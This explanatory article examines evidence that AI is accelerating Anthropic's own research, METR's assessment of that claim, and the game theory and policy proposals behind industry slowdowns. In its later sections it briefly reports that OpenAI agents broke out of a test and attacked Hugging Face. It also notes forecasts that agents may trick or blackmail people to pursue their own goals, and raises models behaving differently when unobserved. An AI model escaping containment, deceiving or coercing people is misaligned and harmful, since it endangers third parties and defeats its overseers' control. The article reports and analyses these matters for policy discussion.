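METR had good reason to be impartial. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review that member's work.

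But METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence. It worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic denied a few of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

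The redactions are the biggest obstacle to checking the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who could see it might therefore reach a different conclusion, in either direction.

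### How does the index measure progress?

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index is useful because no single test can compare models over a long period, since early models fail almost every question on a hard test and later models correctly answer almost every question on an easy one.

Epoch's index gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between them:

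score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

Here k is how steeply scores on that test rise as models improve. A computer looks for the values of C, D and k that best match all the known scores. Two models that took different tests can then be compared, as long as other models took both sets of tests.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 130 and a k of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 scores 50%, and one at 140 scores 73%. Models at 160 and 170 score 95% and 98%. A ten-point gain on the index therefore raises the score by 23 percentage points from 130 but by only 3 from 160, where a few badly written questions could hide the improvement.

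This problem, called saturation, increasingly affects Anthropic's tests, and METR has also encountered it in its tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

METR estimated the speed-up by comparing how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models therefore made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

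The interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The factor also depends on how far apart in difficulty the hard tests really are. Suppose a company gains 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, a speed-up factor of 1.9. The factor falls to about 1.1 if each of the later points represents only 60% as much progress as an earlier one, and rises to almost 2.9 if each represents 50% more. METR's estimates also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of tasks. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

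METR's estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do, which could make the comparison with them misleading.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at the old pace. The unreleased models make this less likely, as Mowshowitz notes, but outsiders can't test them.

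An index can also mislead about what kind of progress a company is making. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which would make it a better measure of Claude's ability to help with AI research but a worse one of its usefulness for other work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase equals 0.9 times the old pace. AI would then contribute about 0.7 times the old pace, and without it Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the factor were only 1.3, AI's 80% share would equal about a quarter of the old pace.

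METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

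A new idea from human researchers can also speed up progress. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024, when AI wrote little of the code at Anthropic. Rodriguez replies that a breakthrough, a hiring spree or new data could have started the recent acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This is plausible, but several discoveries in a row could also sustain an acceleration, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning on this point.

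The source of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

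Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's figures don't quite prove this, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a factor of 1.9 becomes about 1.6. But the first condition also covers progress that Anthropic expects, so the company can meet it before the measured factor reaches 2.

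### What do Anthropic's own measurements add?

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This shows how its engineers work but not how much more they achieve. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those lines and the engineer writes 20, Claude's share is 80% but the amount of code is the same. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is also 80%, but there is five times as much code.

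Anthropic has evidence of higher output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output would increase if they produced eight times as much code. He finds that output more than doubles under every standard economic model he considered, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That assumption is doubtful, since Anthropic itself warns that quantity is not quality. Kwa also notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

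A large share of AI-written code doesn't by itself show that research has sped up. AI wrote a similar share of Google DeepMind's code, but Google found no significant acceleration of its research.

The claim that Claude "leads" research work is more relevant. The 26% that Anthropic announced in September 2026 was for August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed, so errors in those ratings could distort the result.

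Even if the 26% is correct, it can't account for a doubling. If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The calculation is rough, because Claude may also do work nobody would otherwise have done. But it suggests that most of the speed-up would have to come from Claude helping people with work they still lead. Staff likewise told METR that AI mainly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions, though these might soon matter more.

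### Why are staff surveys weak evidence?

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, by clicking an emoji, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, since an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

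People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed in the spring reported that AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier research, in which developers' impressions differed from their measured performance.

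In that research, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. AI tools have improved a lot since then. METR began a new trial in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) think this probably made the trial underestimate AI's benefit, because it was missing the developers who rely most on AI and may gain most from it.

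A later METR experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). This is better evidence than an opinion poll, but it comes from a pilot with a single task that a computer could score.

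Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and so posed very little risk of automating research and development in any field. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to be informative. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

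In May, METR (2026) criticised this argument. It thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

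Six months later, METR's study of Anthropic found the kind of acceleration that it had accused the company of overlooking.

### Can AI do research without people?

Kirgis and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work and asked the original authors to judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers.

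Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and Anthropic has released better models since. The authors may also have preferred their own approach to a question they knew well. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence. Agents did much better in Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors, where people had already defined success as a number. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to convince an expert that the research itself was good.

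OpenAI's data on how its researchers use agents also suggests that the work is harder than tests imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability in real use grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He argues that tests favour tasks that a computer can clearly mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published anything as detailed.

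Naam's evidence doesn't contradict METR's finding of a doubling. Naam checks the length of tasks that agents can do against forecasts, while METR compares how fast Anthropic's models are improving with how fast they improved before. Agents that fail at long tasks can still speed up research if they save people many hours on short ones. Naam's evidence is a stronger objection to using METR's result to predict that full automation is near.

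### Which results really conflict?

Many of the published figures look inconsistent because they answer different questions.

| Measurement | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic | 1.9 times | Progress of Anthropic's models after and before October 2025 |
| Google's index | 1.3 times, not statistically significant | Progress of Gemini after and before April 2026 |
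| Anthropic's merged code | 8 times | Code per engineer in spring 2026 and in 2024 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | About 12 times | Employees' estimates of their work with and without AI |
| METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers' estimates of the value of their work with and without AI |
| METR's pilot experiment | 1.8 times | Speed on one task with a newer and an older model |

An engineer could produce eight times as much code at a company whose models improve only twice as fast, because writing code is only part of the work. The results of METR's study and its pilot are almost equal by coincidence, because the pilot measures one model's advantage over another, while the study covers everything that affected Anthropic's progress.

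The two surveys conflict more directly, since respondents to both reported how much AI helped them. METR conducted its survey earlier and included people outside Anthropic, who did not have the company's unreleased models. These differences could explain part of the gap between 2 and 12, but probably not all of it.

Google's and METR's conclusions also differ, although their numbers are compatible. Google's figure of 1.3 is at the low end of what METR considers plausible for Anthropic. Google may have automated less of its research than Anthropic, or its data, which covers only about six months after its cut-off date, may be too limited to detect a similar acceleration. METR's study covers only Anthropic, and Google did its own assessment of Argon, as OpenAI did of its research intern. An outside review of both companies' unreleased models would show whether Anthropic is unusual.

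## Why do companies pursue automated research while asking for a slower pace?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher. Pachocki wrote in an essay the same day that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace". Six days later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), even though Anthropic was handing a growing share of its research to Claude.

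A company can sincerely ask for a slower pace while pursuing automated research. It may want the whole industry to slow down but expect to fall behind if it slows down alone. This explains much of what OpenAI and Anthropic have done, although each has also accepted some delays on its own. At OpenAI, one of these delays mostly moved computing power to other research.

### Why would each company continue?

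Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to continue at full speed or slow down. The numbers rank the outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If one company slows down while another continues, the one that continues gains a large lead. Both would rather slow down together than race, because a race leaves less time to make the models safe.

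A does better by continuing whether B slows (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies.

Even if A knows that B has slowed down, A would still get more by continuing. Verification helps if a company loses something when it is caught cheating. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, choose again every month, and go back to racing as soon as one catches the other cheating. If both keep the agreement for a year, each gets 3 a month, or 36 in total. A company that cheats from the start gets 4 a month until the other finds out and 2 a month afterwards. Its total for the year is 26 if the other company needs one month to find out, and 40 if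 it needs eight.

Inspectors would therefore have to discover this kind of cheating within six months, and in practice sooner, because the cheater would keep the lead it had built up.

Some companies may also rank the outcomes differently. If A fears its own progress enough to prefer slowing together over continuing alone, it will slow down whenever it is confident that B will too. A would then need proof that B had slowed, but it would keep its own promise without the threat of a penalty.

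### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic also explained that verification is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the chips have many other uses. Whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic pointed to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that countries can solve such problems, but noted that the necessary infrastructure and trust took decades to build. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found that the proposal lacked specifics.

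A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would accomplish much less. It would change which company was ahead without giving governments and the public a way to decide what should happen next.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included the change in a list of reasons to doubt the company, and Mowshowitz reproduced the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

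The two-company game suggests a defence of the change. If B knows that A will slow down whatever happens, B gets a payoff of 4 by continuing, so an unconditional pledge gives B no reason to slow down. But a company may never have to keep a conditional pledge, because at least one rival will probably always refuse to slow down. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to Anthropic's June offer.

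### How does rivalry affect caution?

Companies also choose how careful to be as well as whether to continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

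The teams also have a level of enmity, e. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who builds a working AI. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on the same safety level:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d ÷ μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team already had a 1 ÷ n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety only makes a disaster more likely by d. At the safety level in the formula, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so no team benefits from changing its safety level.

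| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% |

The race is more dangerous when there are more teams and safer when there is less enmity between them. A wider range of capability among the teams also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

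Knowing each other's capabilities can make the race between teams more dangerous. For the two teams in the first row, it raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The leading team then takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, and a lead over a single rival is usually small.

Frontier developers resemble this dangerous case in some ways. There are several of them, often only weeks or months apart, and they can see each other's test scores. Amodei's belief that authoritarian states must not build AI first amounts to high enmity towards those states.

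But the model has a single winner, whereas the real lead has passed between companies many times. Safety also only slows companies down in the model, when in practice carelessness can slow them down too, as it did when OpenAI had to stop some of its training in July 2026.

If the model is right about information, inspectors should check a company's precautions without telling its rivals how capable its models are.

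### Who has asked for a slower pace?

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The full text is in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

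Pachocki and Amodei both signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it. OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios. By a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

The signatories gave the prisoner's dilemma as their reason for involving the government, writing that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, Geoff Penington, works at OpenAI, which is trying to find big improvements in training. He wrote that he used to wish such improvements were easier to find, and now somewhat wished they were harder to find.

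Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that so many senior people could sign the letter because its wording was mild.

In September, Pachocki went further than the letter. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He wants the companies' voluntary safety rules to become legal requirements for continued development, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

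Amodei gave two reasons for his call that month. He believed AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and attacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

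Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good subjects for alignment research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

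His plan has three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Banks already have some supervisors who work this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

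Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk endorsed the call but said research itself was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to slow automated research, because a company can do that research with models it never releases.

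### Objections from governments and industry

President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If winning matters most, slowing down makes sense only if China slows down too.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis. Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. In the two-company game, both sides gain equally by slowing together, but a country that is behind has less reason to accept a deal that keeps it behind.

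The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is far less than an agreement on pace. An IFP policy report recommends using the talks between them to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods.

A slowdown could also be expensive. Axios reports that about 40% of the value of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

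Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports two objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He objects that Amodei would give officials the power to stop AI development without explaining how to keep them in check. He also thinks rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect Anthropic and its main rivals from new competitors. The second objection is plausible, because Anthropic could benefit from such rules even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

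Other critics want much more than a slower pace. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligence permanently.

### Would automated research make AI safer?

OpenAI gives safety as one reason for automating research. An automated researcher could work on alignment, as in the Superalignment plan of 2023, and on defences against dangerous AI systems.

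Pachocki adds that progress in safety has usually depended on progress in AI generally. For example, companies could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. He also doubts that people will soon understand, without help from more powerful AI, how a model's values carry over to new situations.

He thinks defence is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he expects some agents to pursue their own goals by tricking or blackmailing people. Defenders would need powerful AI to secure important systems and stop rogue agents in real time.

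Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular, because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. It isn't circular if other people will build dangerous systems anyway. But every company can make the same argument, and each company that acts on it gives the others more to defend against. The argument is much weaker as an objection to a coordinated slowdown, since attackers' models would then improve more slowly too. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

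The argument about alignment works only if automation helps alignment research enough for it to keep up with the rest of AI research. This is doubtful, because agents do best on tasks that a computer can score, and a computer can't easily score whether a model would still behave well if it believed nobody was watching. OpenAI writes that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

Automation could make a slowdown more useful. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents sped up the best alignment researchers. He now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome. On this view, companies should let agents work on alignment while slowing work on making models more capable.

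In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives another reason for Anthropic to stay at the frontier, which is that it can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

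Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but thinks the leader has more influence.

### Where did OpenAI's computing power go?

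OpenAI has published the best evidence of what happens when a developer slows down. After discovering the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down part of its training system and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed work on a model because of cyber risks.

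The following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the other models were already using about three times as many GPUs as Astra-class models. If OpenAI had been using 100 GPUs, Astra-class models would have used about 25 and the others about 75. Astra-class models would then have lost about 15 GPUs and the others gained about 13, so the total would have fallen by only about 2.

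The figures cover a single week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. They also measure computing power, not progress. An experiment on an older model may teach researchers less about how to build the next one, so OpenAI's research could have slowed by more than 2%. The restriction also achieved OpenAI's aim of limiting work on a potentially dangerous model until that work was more secure.

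Such a restriction is a weak way to slow AI research in general, though, because researchers will find another use for the chips. A limit on a company's total training would avoid this problem. Companies could also agree to use the spare chips for alignment research. OpenAI writes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use computing power freed by new controls.

The restrictions were too brief to delay Astra much. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after tightening them.

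### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. These details come from UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

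In the simple game, a company that slows down alone gets the worst result. Anthropic still chose to delay, perhaps because it thought the reduction in risk was worth a short delay even if nobody else slowed down. The delay also had commercial benefits, since better protection against theft helps Anthropic keep its lead and, if Amodei is right about recruitment, a reputation for caution helps it hire.

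A six-week delay could still set Anthropic back. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic has continued smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that they never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did postpone the training.

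Anthropic's competitors kept developing AI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These limits would constrain future systems but would not by themselves slow the automation of research today.

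### How would a speed limit on self-improvement work?

Amodei called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". To prevent it, he wants a mandatory waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, although it can use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei suggests that Congress require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

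With two-month training runs, a company could train at most six generations a year. If each new model had to help design the next before training could begin, a 14-day wait between runs would reduce this to about five, a 60-day wait to three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The wait would also give people time to study each model before it influenced the next one.

The waiting period would probably make little difference today, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is often almost as good. It would matter more if each new model greatly accelerated research, as Amodei fears. But the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, so someone would have to decide whether a task counted as safety research, and at Anthropic the company itself makes that decision.

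Amodei believes only a law would make every company comply. His proposal would also require risk assessments before each new training run, independent tests that could lead regulators to block a model, and evaluators inside each company. An American law could solve much of the coordination problem between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it would not bind developers in China, so it would not answer Trump's main objection.
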